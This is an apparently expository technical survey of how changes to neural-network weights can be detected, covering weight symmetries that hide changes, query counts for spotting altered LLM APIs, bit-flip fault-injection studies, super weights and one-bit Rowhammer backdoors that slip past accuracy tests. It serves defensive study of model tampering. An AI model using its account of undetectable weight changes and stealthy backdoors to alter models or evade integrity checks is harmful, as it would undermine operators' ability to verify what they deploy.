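Suppose a classifier reads pixel values between 0 and 1 and has a hidden unit that computes max(0, x − 3) from a single pixel x. The unit outputs 0 for every image, so its outgoing weights always multiply 0, and changing one of them from 0.5 to a million would not affect the answer for any image. Changing the unit's bias from −3 to −2 would also have no effect, but changing it to −0.5 would make the unit respond to values of x above 0.5. *Local Identifiability of Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (2022) points out that deleting such a unit would not change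 the function the network computes.

The number of inactive units in a language model depends on its design. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that many units never activated on a large and varied collection of text. These units may be permanently off, or they may respond to patterns too rare to appear in the collection. If they respond to rare patterns, a query could reveal a change to the weights of such a unit only if it happened to contain the right pattern.

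*Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) found consistently few inactive units in Llama, Qwen and Mistral models. It suggests this is because these models use SiLU, a function that outputs a small negative number where ReLU (which replaces negative values with zero) outputs exactly 0. SiLU turns −10 into about −0.00045, so a changed weight behind such a unit has a tiny effect, which rounding may erase. Some newer designs encourage units to stay at zero to save computation. The setting recommended in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) leaves over 30% of units inactive through a whole training step of about a million tokens.

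Reordering hidden units along with their weights also leaves the outputs unchanged, because the next layer sums the units' contributions and a sum doesn't depend on order. A layer of 128 units has about 3.9 × 10²¹⁵ possible orders (Deng, Shen and Xiong, 2026, *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*).

The rescaling in the earlier three-weight example works for any ReLU unit. Multiplying the unit's incoming weights and bias by any positive number multiplies its output by the same number, and dividing its outgoing weights by that number cancels the change.

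Someone can change every nonzero parameter of a deep ReLU classifier without changing its output probabilities, by rescaling the hidden layers and shifting the last layer's biases. If they scale the outputs of the first hidden layer by 2, the second by 4, the third by 8, and so on, every weight leading into a hidden layer doubles, and the hidden biases are multiplied by 2, 4, 8 and so on. With three hidden layers, dividing the last layer's weights by 8 compensates for the scaling. Adding the same number to all of the last layer's biases raises every logit equally, which leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) lists this shift among the known symmetries.

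A change to one parameter or to all of them can be undetectable from a network's outputs, even in principle. The number of changed parameters, k, therefore does not by itself determine whether a change can be detected.

Language models' weights can also be changed without changing their outputs. Their attention layers compare "query" and "key" vectors by multiplying them together, so doubling all the query weights and halving all the key weights leaves every comparison the same. Zhao and colleagues show that, in the standard attention layer, the same is true of multiplying the query weights by any invertible matrix and applying its inverse on the key side. *QuaRot* (2024) changes almost every weight in the model while preserving the output. It rotates the vectors that pass between layers, by multiplying the weights that produce them by a rotation matrix and the weights that take them as input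 by its inverse.

The rotation leaves the outputs unchanged because many language models use RMSNorm, which rescales each vector to a standard length, and rotating a vector doesn't change its length. An older alternative, LayerNorm, also subtracts the average of the vector's entries. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that, because of this subtraction, most rotations change the outputs unless one first rewrites the network in an equivalent form. *ARO* (2026) left LayerNorm in place and found that the outputs shifted only very slightly.

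These results assume exact arithmetic. Scaling by powers of two is exact in floating-point formats unless a number becomes too large or too small to store. A general rotation requires rounding nearly every weight, and reordering changes the order of additions, so a very sensitive test might detect either change from the rounding errors.

Deng and colleagues prove that, for ReLU networks, reordering and positive rescaling are the only smooth rules (roughly, rules determined by a Taylor series) that preserve the function at every setting of the parameters. A particular network can allow other changes that preserve its function, for example when it has an inactive unit. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) shows that such networks make up a non-negligible share of all possible parameter settings.

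Rescaling a working unit changes at least one incoming and one outgoing weight, and swapping two different units changes at least two stored numbers. Changing a single weight can therefore leave the outputs the same only if the network has some special feature, such as an inactive unit.

Changes that leave the outputs the same are also a small fraction of all possible changes. Rescaling gives each hidden unit one free direction in parameter space, along which the weights can change without altering the function. In a deep network with W units per layer, Deng and colleagues' count implies that about one independent direction in W + 1 is free, or one in 4,097 for a width of 4,096. A random change to all the weights will almost certainly alter the function, if only slightly.

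A change can also leave the outputs the same on the tester's inputs but alter them on others. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) notes that the first layer's weights can change by any amount along a direction that is absent from the data without affecting the outputs on that data. For example, if the corner pixel is black in every test image, the weights on that pixel could take any value and every test would still pass, though a single image with a bright corner might expose the change.

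### How far the weights must move to change a label

When a change does alter the function, a tester who sees only labels may still miss it. Evans and Tanner prove that a parameter change can alter the label of a correctly classified input x only if

γ(x; θ) ≤ 2^((p−1)/p) · L_θ · ‖Δθ‖_p.

The symbols have these meanings:

- θ is the vector of all the original parameters.
- γ(x; θ) is the margin, which is the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit among the other classes.
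- Δθ is the vector of changes to the parameters, and ‖Δθ‖_p is its length. With p = 2 this is the usual Euclidean distance, and with p = 1 it is the sum of the absolute changes.
- L_θ is the Lipschitz constant, the most that the vector of logits for x can move per unit of distance that the parameters move.
- 2^((p−1)/p) is a constant that equals √2 for p = 2 and 1 for p = 1.

Changing the parameters by Δθ moves the logit vector by at most L_θ‖Δθ‖. To change the label, this movement must close the gap γ between the correct class's logit and another class's logit. In Euclidean distance, the shortest way to close it is to lower the first logit by γ/2 and raise the second by γ/2, which moves the logit vector by γ/√2. Therefore, any parameter change smaller than γ/(√2 L_θ) does not change the label.

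In the earlier three-weight network, the input x = 1 gives logits of 2 and 1, so the margin is 1. Suppose only the last two weights can change. The hidden unit outputs 1, so the logits move exactly as far as these weights do, and L_θ is 1. No change shorter than 1/√2, about 0.71, can alter the label. This bound is exact because lowering the larger logit's weight by 0.5 and raising the other by 0.5 is a change of that length and produces a tie.

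In larger networks the bound can be far more conservative. Evans and Tanner trained ResNet18, an image classifier, so that pruning would set off a backdoor. They then pruned it by increasing amounts and tracked the label it gave one image. The image's margin was 2.55 and they estimated L_θ at about 564, so the label is safe as long as the parameters move less than about 0.0032. Pruning 10% of the weights moved the parameters by 0.0020, and the label stayed the same, as the bound requires. The label changed only at 17% pruning, after the parameters had moved by 0.0914, about 29 times the safe distance.

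One reason for the gap is that the bound is calculated for the most damaging direction of weight change, and pruning need not move the weights in exactly that direction. The safe distance is also an estimate, because Evans and Tanner measured the network's sensitivity at the original weights. A strict guarantee would need the highest sensitivity anywhere between the old weights and the new ones.

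The Euclidean bound depends on how far the parameters moved in total, whatever the value of k. A distance of 0.0032 could come from one weight moving by 0.0032, or from all of ResNet18's roughly 11 million weights moving by about a millionth each.

The minimum size of the change also depends on its location. For a change confined to one layer, Evans and Tanner derive the exact minimum, provided that the later layers are locally invertible. With a single input, it is the distance the layer's output must move, divided by the length of the vector coming into the layer. In a small five-layer network, this minimum was 0.42 for the first layer and about 0.10 for each of the last two. When they trained single layers to change the label, none succeeded with a change smaller than the formula's minimum. Using an approximate version of the calculation, they also found later layers more sensitive in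 the language model Phi-2.

The bound implies that inputs the network classifies confidently are poor tests. If every test input has a large margin, a small enough change can't alter any labels, no matter how many inputs the tester tries. Smaller changes can alter the labels of inputs with small margins, though the bound doesn't guarantee that they will.

### How many queries the best test needs

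A language model that samples its tokens at random gives a tester more to measure than a label does. If a change raises the top token's probability from 60% to 61%, it remains the top token, but it will appear more often over enough queries. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the work on log probabilities, calculates how well the best possible test can detect a change.

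The tester sends one prompt n times and records the first token of each answer. Meanwhile, the parameters may have changed from θ to θ + εh. Here h is a direction, written as a vector of length 1 with one entry for each parameter, and ε is the distance moved along it. For a small change, the best test depends on a single number, a squared signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR²(h) = hᵀJᵀF⁻¹Jh.

Its parts are as follows:

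- p is the vector of probabilities that the original model gives to the possible first tokens. It leaves out the last token, whose probability follows from the others because they all sum to 1.
- J, the Jacobian, is a table of slopes with a row for each token in p and a column for each parameter. An entry gives the rate at which that token's probability rises as that parameter increases.
- Jh combines the slopes along the direction h. It gives the rate at which each probability changes as the parameters move, which is the signal.
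- F = diag(p) − ppᵀ is the covariance matrix of one sampled token, which describes the noise. It has pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) on the diagonal and −pᵢpⱼ everywhere else.
- F⁻¹ is the inverse of F. Statisticians call F⁻¹ the Fisher information of the token distribution, so the letter F can mislead.
- The raised T turns a column of numbers into a row (or flips a table in the same way), so that the whole product comes to a single number.

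SNR² multiplies out to the sum, over all tokens including the last, of each token's squared rate of change divided by its probability. The same absolute change therefore raises SNR² more when the token is rare, so a rise from 1% to 2% is much easier to detect than a rise from 50% to 51%.

Let α be the false-alarm rate, and let Q_α be the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α. Chauvin and colleagues show that the best test's miss rate approaches the probability that a standard normal variable falls below Q_α − ε√n · SNR(h). Setting the miss rate to β and solving for n gives

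n = (Q_α + Q_β)² / (ε² SNR²(h)).

Halving the distance ε quadruples the number of queries.

For one changed parameter, h is 1 in that parameter's position and 0 everywhere else. Then ε is the amount by which the parameter changes, and Jh is its column of J. The SNR² is the sum over all tokens of the parameter's squared slope for that token divided by the token's probability. For a weight behind an inactive unit, every slope is 0, so the formula correctly gives an infinite number of queries.

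Suppose a prompt has only two possible first tokens, each with probability one half, and the tester knows these probabilities. A change to one weight then shifts the gap between the two logits from 0 to 0.01.

1. The favoured token's probability is 1/(1 + e^(−gap)), which has a slope of 1/4 at a gap of 0. Its probability therefore rises by 0.0025, to 0.5025.
2. The other token's probability falls by the same amount, so ε²SNR² = 0.0025²/0.5 + 0.0025²/0.5 = 0.000025.
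3. For 5% false alarms Q_α is 1.645, and for 20% misses Q_β is 0.842.
4. The number of queries is (1.645 + 0.842)²/0.000025, or about 247,000.

Even this is optimistic, because the best test requires knowing in advance which token the change would favour. A tester who has to watch for a shift in either direction needs about 314,000 queries. A tester who knows the direction but has to estimate the baseline by sampling the reference model needs about 495,000 queries to each model.

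Log probabilities avoid this sampling noise. At temperature 1, the difference between two tokens' log probabilities equals the gap between their logits. A shift of 0.01 in that gap would show up in a single answer if the service reports enough digits and its noise floor is below 0.01.

### From one changed weight to many

Chauvin and colleagues don't give a rule for how the number of queries depends on k, but their formula implies one. Suppose k weights change, and each one alone would shift the logit gap by g in either direction. For small changes, the shifts add up, and the number of queries is inversely proportional to the square of the total shift.

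If each of the k weights is equally likely to raise or lower the gap by g, independently of the others, the total shift is typically about g√k. Its square grows like k, so the number of queries needed falls roughly as 1/k. If all the weights shift the gap in the same direction, the total is kg and the number of queries falls as 1/k². If the shifts cancel, the total is 0 and this prompt may never reveal the change.

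The table applies this to the two-token example, with g = 0.01.

| Changed weights (k) | How their effects combine | Shift in the logit gap | Queries needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 0.01 | about 247,000 |
| 100 | independent | about 0.1 | about 2,500 |
| 100 | aligned | 1 | about 30 |
| 100 | cancelling | 0 | no number is enough |

For the aligned changes, the formula gives 25 queries. An exact calculation gives 28, because a shift of 1 is too large for the formula's linear approximation to be accurate.

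The figure for independent changes is also only a typical value. If each of the 100 weights shifts the gap by exactly 0.01 up or down at random, the shifts cancel completely about 8% of the time. Another prompt would usually reveal the change, because the same weights affect different prompts differently. With rescaling, however, the effects cancel on every prompt.

This scaling assumes that each weight moves by the same amount however many others change, so the total distance grows with k. If the total distance is fixed instead, each weight moves less as k grows. For independent changes, this cancels the effect of changing more weights, so the number of queries doesn't depend on k. For aligned changes, the number of queries falls as 1/k.

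The reinforcement-learning run described earlier changed about 1.6 billion weights. If the effects of these changes were independent, their typical total would be about 40,000 times the size of one effect, since 40,000 is the square root of 1.6 billion. Each change would then need to shift the gap by only 0.00000025 for a typical total of 0.01. But training moves weights in a coordinated way, so the real total could be much larger or smaller on a given prompt.

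### Why tied answers are so sensitive

Temperature offers a way to reduce the number of queries. A language model divides its logits by the temperature τ before applying softmax, so a low temperature exaggerates the gaps between them. Chauvin and colleagues rewrite their formula to include it:

SNR²(h) = (1/τ²) · hᵀJ_zᵀΣJ_zh.

Here J_z is a table of slopes for the logits instead of the probabilities, and Σ is the same kind of covariance matrix as F but includes every token. SNR² is the variance of the logits' rates of change across tokens drawn from the model, divided by τ². If a change raises all the logits equally, this variance is 0, which is why the softmax shift can't be detected from the outputs.

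Lowering the temperature makes 1/τ² larger, but it also changes the token probabilities inside Σ. The net effect depends on whether two or more tokens tie for the highest probability.

If two tokens tie, each keeps a probability of one half at every temperature. The sensitivity then depends on temperature only through the factor 1/τ², which grows without limit as τ approaches 0. At a temperature of 0.01, the single-weight change that shifts the gap by 0.01 has the same effect on the probabilities as a shift of 1 at temperature 1. It raises the favoured token's probability from 50% to 73%, and the tester needs about 30 queries instead of 247,000.

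If one token leads, its probability approaches 1 as the temperature falls. The variance then shrinks much faster than 1/τ² grows, so the sensitivity approaches zero. Suppose the gap between the top two tokens is 0.2. At temperature 1, the gap hardly matters, and detecting a shift of 0.01 takes about 250,000 queries. At temperature 0.01, the second token appears about once in 485 million answers. Narrowing the gap by 0.01 raises that to about once in 178 million, but a tester would almost certainly see only the leading token in both cases.

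Chauvin and colleagues call prompts with a tie for first place *border inputs* and build a detector, B3IT, on them. The margin bound also suggests using these inputs, because at a tie the margin is 0, so the distance over which the label is guaranteed not to change is also 0.

Even with unlimited sensitivity, a tester needs more than one query, because an unchanged model with two tied tokens will sometimes give the same answer several times in a row. If the tester raises an alarm when all the answers match, five queries would cause false alarms about 6% of the time, and six about 3%. Chauvin and colleagues prove that for any test that tells a two-way tie from a single winner using n samples from each model, the false-alarm and miss rates add up to at least 1/2ⁿ⁺¹.

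### Where the assumptions fail

The formula assumes that a change is small enough for its effect on the probabilities to be proportional to its size. Flipping the top exponent bit usually changes a parameter far too much for that, so the slope at the original value doesn't reliably predict the effect. Experiments that flip real bits are more informative. Because computers round their results, a very small change can also leave every computed logit the same even when the slope is nonzero.

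Chauvin and colleagues found many exact ties between logits, which should almost never happen if logits are arbitrary real numbers. They attribute the ties to rounding and to noise between runs, both of which probably limit how small a change a tie can reveal. BF16 values between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so two logits rounded to BF16 can tie at exactly 20, and a shift of 0.01 would usually leave both there. If the tie comes from noise, the noise acts rather like a temperature that the tester can't lower, and a shift much smaller than the noise will barely change how often each token wins.

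Setting the temperature to 0 may not reproduce the theoretical limit either. Many services behaved differently at exactly 0 than their behaviour at very low temperatures would suggest. Chauvin and colleagues suspect the services have hard-coded rules for this setting.

The query counts also assume that each answer is an independent draw. A server often processes several requests together, and identical requests in one batch may share the same rounding errors. Thirty such answers could carry much less information than 30 independent ones. Rounding also depends on batch size, which varies with how busy the server is. Heavier traffic could therefore change how often each tied token is output and cause a false alarm, even though the parameters haven't changed.

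The theory covers only the first token of each answer. Longer answers contain more evidence, but each token depends on the ones before it, which makes the analysis much harder.

For a single changed weight, the most important assumption is that the change, in direction h, shifts the tied logits by different amounts. Otherwise, sensitivity at a tie does not grow without limit. Chauvin and colleagues prove that the assumption holds for almost every direction, which covers a random change to all the weights at once, but a change to only one weight can be an exception.

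The last layer of Llama 3.1 8B shows how common these exceptions can be. It has about 525 million weights, 4,096 for each of about 128,000 tokens. If "yes" and "no" tie for first place, only the 8,192 weights for those two tokens affect the tied logits. A small change to any other weight in the layer leaves the tie intact, so a tester can't detect it with that prompt at very low temperatures. To cover the whole layer, the tester would need border inputs whose ties together include every token in the vocabulary.

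## Experiments that alter one parameter and observe the outputs

In experiments, most changes to a single parameter have no visible effect. A few ruin the model, and some deliberately chosen changes alter the answers only for inputs that an attacker has prepared. Researchers study these effects by fault injection, in which a program changes a number in a copy of the model, runs the copy on test questions and then restores the original value. An ordinary accuracy test, which counts correct answers, easily detects a ruined model but can miss the other changes.

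### Random flips, bit by bit

The harm from a random bit flip depends mostly on the bit's position. In *Work in Progress* (2023), Santriaji, Algary and colleagues tested a small network with 34,720 32-bit weights that recognizes handwritten digits with 98% accuracy. For each bit position, they flipped that bit in a randomly chosen weight, measured the accuracy, and repeated this more than 1,000 times. At 28 of the 32 positions, even the worst flip reduced accuracy by no more than 5%. The worst flip of the top exponent bit reduced accuracy to 16.5%, not far above the 10% expected from guessing. Flipping the sign bit or either of two lower exponent bits could also reduce accuracy to below 80%.

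Flipping any of the four exponent bits just below the top one did little harm, even though it changes a weight's magnitude by a larger factor than flipping a lower exponent bit. Santriaji and colleagues attribute this to the network's activation function, but a simpler explanation may be the number format. In any weight with a magnitude between about 0.008 and 2, those four bits are already 1, so flipping one shrinks the weight almost to zero, and losing one small weight rarely affects a network's output much. The lower exponent bits are often 0, and flipping one of the two harmful ones from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 4 or 16.

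*Fault injection analysis of Real NVP normalising flow model* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a 32-bit network used to detect anomalies in satellite data. Flipping fraction bits did no harm, and the damage was greatest among the lower exponent bits. The top exponent bit was always 0, and flipping it could produce infinity or "not a number", an error value that spreads through later calculations.

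### Random flips in language models

Sun, Coalson and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Model Inference*, ran over 13 million fault injections on language models. Modern GPU memory can correct a single flipped bit, so their tests of stored weights flipped two random bits in the same weight. The worst result was on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, where Qwen2.5-7B lost 13.09% of its accuracy and Falcon3-7B lost 9.36%. Losses were usually much smaller, with an average of 2.28% across all tasks, models and types of fault, including faults in the computation itself.

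On the maths problems, 13.28% of outputs under stored-weight faults were distorted, with repeated or meaningless tokens. Flipping the top exponent bit could explain nearly all of these, because it makes a typical weight enormous and two bits picked at random from 16 include it 12.5% of the time. Flipping fraction bits caused no distorted outputs. Versions of Qwen2.5-7B with 4-bit and 8-bit integer weights, which have no exponent bits, kept nearly 100% of their accuracy.

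Other wrong answers were fluent and harder to spot. In one example, a plus sign in the model's working became a minus sign, and the final answer was wrong. A reader would have to redo the calculation to notice the mistake, which would still look like one an unaltered model might make.

Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, flipped one bit of a stored weight at a time in FP16 models. The table gives accuracy without a flip and with one made before the model began reading the prompt. ARC is a set of multiple-choice science questions, and HumanEval is a set of programming tasks.

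| Model | ARC | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 85.2% → 83.8% | 83.0% → 80.7% | 54.3% → 50.6% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 62.3% → 61.0% | 52.9% → 52.2% | 40.8% → 36.6% |
| Gemma 7B | 81.4% → 80.0% | 47.8% → 44.9% | 32.2% → 27.5% |

Each trial used a new random flip, so these averages don't describe a typical flip. Phi's loss of 1.4 points on ARC could mean that every flip does slight damage, or that about 2.3% of flips reduce the model to guessing and the rest do nothing. The results by bit position better fit something closer to the second explanation. If so, an accuracy test of one randomly altered model will usually show either no detectable drop or a large one.

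Flipping a second bit in the same weight more than doubled the drop in Phi's average score over 13 tasks. The average was 65.5% with no fault, 64.0% with one flipped bit and 61.9% with two.

Huang and colleagues also rank number formats by how well models recover from flips, with integers first, followed by FP16, FP32 and BF16. This order makes sense given the formats' layouts. A random flip has a one-in-16 chance of hitting the top exponent bit in FP16 and BF16, and a one-in-32 chance in FP32. Such a flip multiplies a weight by 65,536 in FP16 and by 2¹²⁸ in FP32 and BF16.

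A changed weight can also go unnoticed because the model doesn't use it. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks, called experts, and the others stay idle. A one-bit flip lowered the ARC score of a mixture-of-experts version of Phi by 0.7 points, compared with 1.4 for the ordinary version. Sun and colleagues found the opposite on multiple-choice questions with a model based on Llama 3.2, so the advantage may depend on the model or the test.

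The router is more sensitive. When Sun and colleagues flipped two bits in a router weight during a translation task, the choice of experts changed in 78.6% of trials. At least one output token changed in 47.4% of those trials, or about 37% of the total, but BLEU, a standard score for translation quality, fell by 2.1%. Comparing the text with the original model's output would therefore reveal many changes that barely affect a quality score.

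### Why eight faults can be worse than 100,000

In the tests by Sun and colleagues, faults in a running calculation did less harm on average than faults in stored weights, but *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (Chai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reported far more alarming figures for faults in running calculations. Chai, Liu and colleagues flipped bits in the values that GPU instructions were using, in six models with 124 million to 3.2 billion parameters. One fault made 21.7% of runs abnormal, and eight faults made 85.6% abnormal. If each fault independently had a 21.7% chance of making a run abnormal, eight faults would do so 1 − 0.783⁸ = 86% of the time, almost exactly the observed figure.

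But "abnormal" includes crashes as well as outputs that differ by even one token. Most of the crashes came from illegal memory addresses or similar errors, which a wrong weight would not normally cause. For flips in the low-order bits of a 32-bit value, about 17% of runs crashed, but fewer than 1% finished with a different output. Flipping the top exponent bit silently changed the output in 23.4% of runs for GPT-2 and 24.2% for Llama 3.2. An operator would notice a crash without testing accuracy, so the rates of silent change are the relevant ones for detecting altered weights.

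For weights stored in BF16, the chance of hitting a top exponent bit gives a rough estimate of how likely random flips are to cause visible failure. The chance of at least one such hit is 6.25% for one flip, 40% for eight and 99.8% for 100. Some hits do not ruin the model, since the weight may be connected to an inactive unit, but a BF16 model with 100 random flips would probably fail visibly.

Models can tolerate far more random bit flips when exponent bits aren't involved. In *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*, Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv (2025) flipped random sign bits in 48 image classifiers. For many designs, up to 100,000 flips did not consistently reduce accuracy.

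In each of 500 trials, *Rotated Robustness* (2026) flipped every bit in the 8-bit weights of a small language model, OPT-125M, with probability 0.0003. The model's linear layers contain about 85 million weights, so a trial would flip roughly 200,000 bits. The test measured perplexity, which is e raised to the average negative log probability that the model gives each token of a real text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Most trials left perplexity close to normal, but 26 (5.2%) pushed it above 100.

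For some of these failures, the researchers replayed the flips one at a time and found that a single bit could cause the collapse. If a single bit caused each of the 26 failures, about one bit in 4 million, or fewer than 200 in all those layers, would be enough to cause a collapse by itself. An attacker can target such a bit, though random faults rarely hit one.

### When one chosen change ruins a model

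Experiments with chosen flips show how much harm one change can do, but not how common such changes are. Galil and colleagues found that the image classifier ShuffleNetV2 lost 93.9% of its accuracy after one sign flip. Two sign flips reduced the accuracy of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, a language model with about 30 billion parameters, from 78% to 0%.

More flips do not always do more harm. In one set of tests on ShuffleNetV2, accuracy fell by 59.5% with one flip, 53.7% with two and 82.4% with three. Two errors in the same image filter can partly cancel, as can the effects of several changed weights on a logit.

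In *SBFA*, Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2025) tested seven language models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. In BF16, flipping one bit in each model reduced its MMLU accuracy to 0%, from original scores of 53% to 77%. For Llama 3.1 8B, they found 52 bit flips that could each reduce accuracy below chance. When they changed only 8-bit integer weights, one flip was still enough for six of the seven models, while Gemma 3 12B needed five.

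The changed weights all stayed within the normal range for their layer. Each change was tiny by three of the four measures of size, since it altered one bit of one parameter and moved it a modest distance, but its effect on the outputs was very large. A monitor that checks only for abnormally large weights would miss these changes, but any accuracy test would detect them. Random guessing on a four-choice test scores about 25%, so a score of 0% suggests that the model had stopped giving valid answers.

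### Single flips in Llama, Gemma and Mistral

In November 2026, Wang and colleagues tested single-bit flips in three language models. They used each of five published methods to pick 64 candidate bits per model, flipped one bit at a time in an 8-bit version of the weights, and asked 1,140 MMLU questions after each flip. Each cell in the table gives the number of flips that removed less than a tenth, between a tenth and a half, and at least half of the model's accuracy.

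| Set of 64 flips | Llama-2-7B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 64 / 0 / 0 | 64 / 0 / 0 | 63 / 0 / 1 |
| B | 52 / 12 / 0 | 64 / 0 / 0 | 51 / 1 / 12 |
| C | 59 / 4 / 1 | 64 / 0 / 0 | 63 / 0 / 1 |
| D | 0 / 63 / 1 | 64 / 0 / 0 | 1 / 1 / 62 |
| E | 60 / 4 / 0 | 59 / 2 / 3 | 19 / 1 / 44 |

Although the methods are designed to find harmful bits, 747 of the 960 flips reduced accuracy by less than a tenth. In Mistral, almost all the flips in set A were harmless, while almost all those in set D were ruinous. In Gemma, only five of the 320 flips reduced accuracy by a tenth or more. Wang and colleagues suggest that unusually large internal values may partly explain why some models are more vulnerable, but they did not test this.

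The table understates the damage that set D did to Llama. The unaltered model answered 47.1% of the questions correctly, and guessing would score about 25%, so a model reduced to guessing would lose only about 47% of its accuracy and stay in the middle group. The damage is clearer from perplexity, which rose from 8.4 to at least 1,000 for 61 of the 64 flips.

The test's scoring method can also hide damage. For 60 of the set D flips in Llama, the model's top choice was something other than A, B, C or D on at least 90% of the questions. The accuracy score must have compared only the four letters, because otherwise it would have fallen by much more than half. A user would have seen blank lines or stray words instead of answers.

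The same bit positions did more measurable harm in models that answer open-ended questions about images. Wang and colleagues repeated the flips in three such models built on Llama-2-7B, and all 64 flips in set D reduced accuracy by at least half. The two experiments aren't exactly comparable, since the models' weights may differ. But an open-ended test has no 25% floor from guessing, so it can show more of a collapse in accuracy than a multiple-choice test can.

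Repeated answers can reveal a flip even when accuracy hardly changes. For at least 14 of the set E flips in Llama, accuracy fell by less than a tenth, but the model gave the same answer, usually "A", to more than half of the questions. None of the harmless flips in set A had this effect, so the model probably doesn't normally repeat an answer this often.

Suppose a flip raises the share of "A" answers from 30% to 60%. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate and a 20% miss rate needs about 16 questions to detect this change. With the same error rates, detecting a one-tenth loss of Llama's accuracy, from 47.1% to 42.4%, takes about 690 questions. Counting "A" answers is also simpler than measuring accuracy because it doesn't require an answer key.

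But counting repeated answers would miss other failures. At least 31 of the set E flips in Mistral reduced accuracy by half or more without any one answer making up a majority. Recording both accuracy and the mix of answers would work better and requires no extra queries.

### Super weights

In 2024, Mengxia Yu and colleagues reported that some language models depend on a few "super weights". Removing one of these could raise a model's perplexity by orders of magnitude, even though the model had billions of other weights.

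In July 2026, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag repeated the test in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*. In five models, they set to zero the weights that Yu's team had identified, and all five models collapsed.

| Model | Weights set to zero | Perplexity | ARC-Easy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 8.08 → infinite | 80.3% → 25.6% |
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13.09 → 47,951 | 60.6% → 27.0% |
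| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.59 → 42,024 | 73.3% → 60.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 3 | 7.44 → infinite | 80.8% → 25.1% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.48 → 3,543 | 81.9% → 34.3% |

Only the Mistral result involves a single parameter. Ten questions would usually be enough to detect the change. If the tester raises an alarm when the model gets five or fewer right, the unaltered model causes a false alarm about 3% of the time, and the altered one goes undetected about 2% of the time. The change to OLMo-7B is harder to detect from its answers. Its perplexity rose more than 4,000-fold, but it still chose the right option for 60.5% of the questions, because the test only records which of four fixed answers the model rates most likely.

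In five other models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, Subramanian and colleagues zeroed two of the largest weights and found no measurable effect. They conclude that not all language models have super weights. However, they chose these weights by size alone, while Yu's team had looked for weights that produce extreme internal values, so the five models may have critical weights elsewhere. Llama 3.1 8B does have some vulnerable weights, since Guo and colleagues ruined it with one flip.

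The replication shows that a weight's size is a poor guide to its importance. Removing two of the largest weights in Qwen2.5-1.5B, which had magnitudes of about 1.2, had no effect. Removing two critical weights from OLMo-1B, whose largest weights were only about 0.83, destroyed the model. The more harmful change therefore moved the parameters a shorter distance.

### Backdoors that need one flipped bit

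A single flip can also leave ordinary answers almost unchanged and affect only inputs that contain a trigger, such as a small pattern added to an image. Li, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, created such one-bit backdoors in image classifiers trained on four standard image datasets. On average, the backdoors worked on 99.6% of attempts and reduced accuracy on ordinary inputs by 0.06%. The smallest reduction was 0.005%. *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* extends the result to classifiers with quantised weights, with an average success rate of 98.9% and an average accuracy loss of 0.0%.

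An accuracy test on ordinary images is unlikely to detect such a small loss. Suppose the original classifier is known to be 95% accurate and the backdoor lowers this by 0.06 percentage points, to 94.94%. On 10,000 test images, the altered model would make about six more mistakes. But the number of mistakes varies by about 22 from one random set of that size to another, so six extra mistakes could easily be due to chance.

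The number of images needed to detect the drop is

n = (Q_α√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + Q_β√(p₁(1 − p₁)))² / (p₀ − p₁)²,

where p₀ and p₁ are the accuracies before and after the change. Q_α and Q_β have the same meaning as before, and equal 1.645 and 0.842 for 5% false alarms and 20% misses.

1. With p₀ = 0.95, the first term is 1.645 × 0.2179 = 0.3585.
2. With p₁ = 0.9494, the second term is 0.842 × 0.2192 = 0.1846.
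3. The square of their sum is 0.295.
4. Dividing by 0.0006² gives about 820,000 images.

A less accurate classifier needs a larger test because its score varies more. At 80% accuracy, detecting the same drop takes about 2.75 million images. If the tester also has to estimate the original accuracy on a separate set of images, each model needs roughly twice as many images.

Comparing labels image by image needs far fewer images. If accuracy falls by 0.06 percentage points, the altered model must label at least 0.06% of images differently from the original. With n random images, the chance of finding at least one difference is therefore at least 1 − 0.9994ⁿ. The table compares the two approaches for a classifier that starts at 95% accuracy, allowing each a 20% chance of missing the change.

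| Loss of accuracy | Images needed to see a drop in accuracy | Images needed to find one changed label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06 points | about 820,000 | at most about 2,700 |
| 0.005 points | nearly 120 million | at most about 32,000 |

The tester needs the original model's label for each image, but not the correct label, and so can use any suitable photographs. The tester also assumes that an unaltered classifier always gives the same image the same label. If its labels sometimes change, the tester has to look for more differences than that noise would produce.

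If accuracy is unchanged, this calculation gives no upper limit on the number of images needed. The altered model may still label some ordinary images differently, with gains and losses cancelling out, but it may also label them all the same. In that case the tester would need an image containing the trigger, or the logits as well as the labels. A suitable checksum of the weights in memory would catch the flip without any test images.

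## Tests of checksums on models in memory

A checksum can detect a flipped bit in memory only if it runs after the flip and covers that bit. Most published designs save time by covering only some of the bits or by storing a very short summary. As a result, some miss changes that a cryptographic hash would detect, and a few detect two flips less reliably than one.

### Checking while the model runs

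Checking a model's hash only when it loads misses any bit that flips later. Bits can flip by accident or through Rowhammer, an attack in which a program accesses rows of memory so rapidly that cells in neighbouring rows lose charge and change value. The attacker only needs to run a program on the same machine, and doesn't need permission to write to the model's memory. Even if the hash is checked every hour, the model could give wrong answers for up to an hour before the change is detected.

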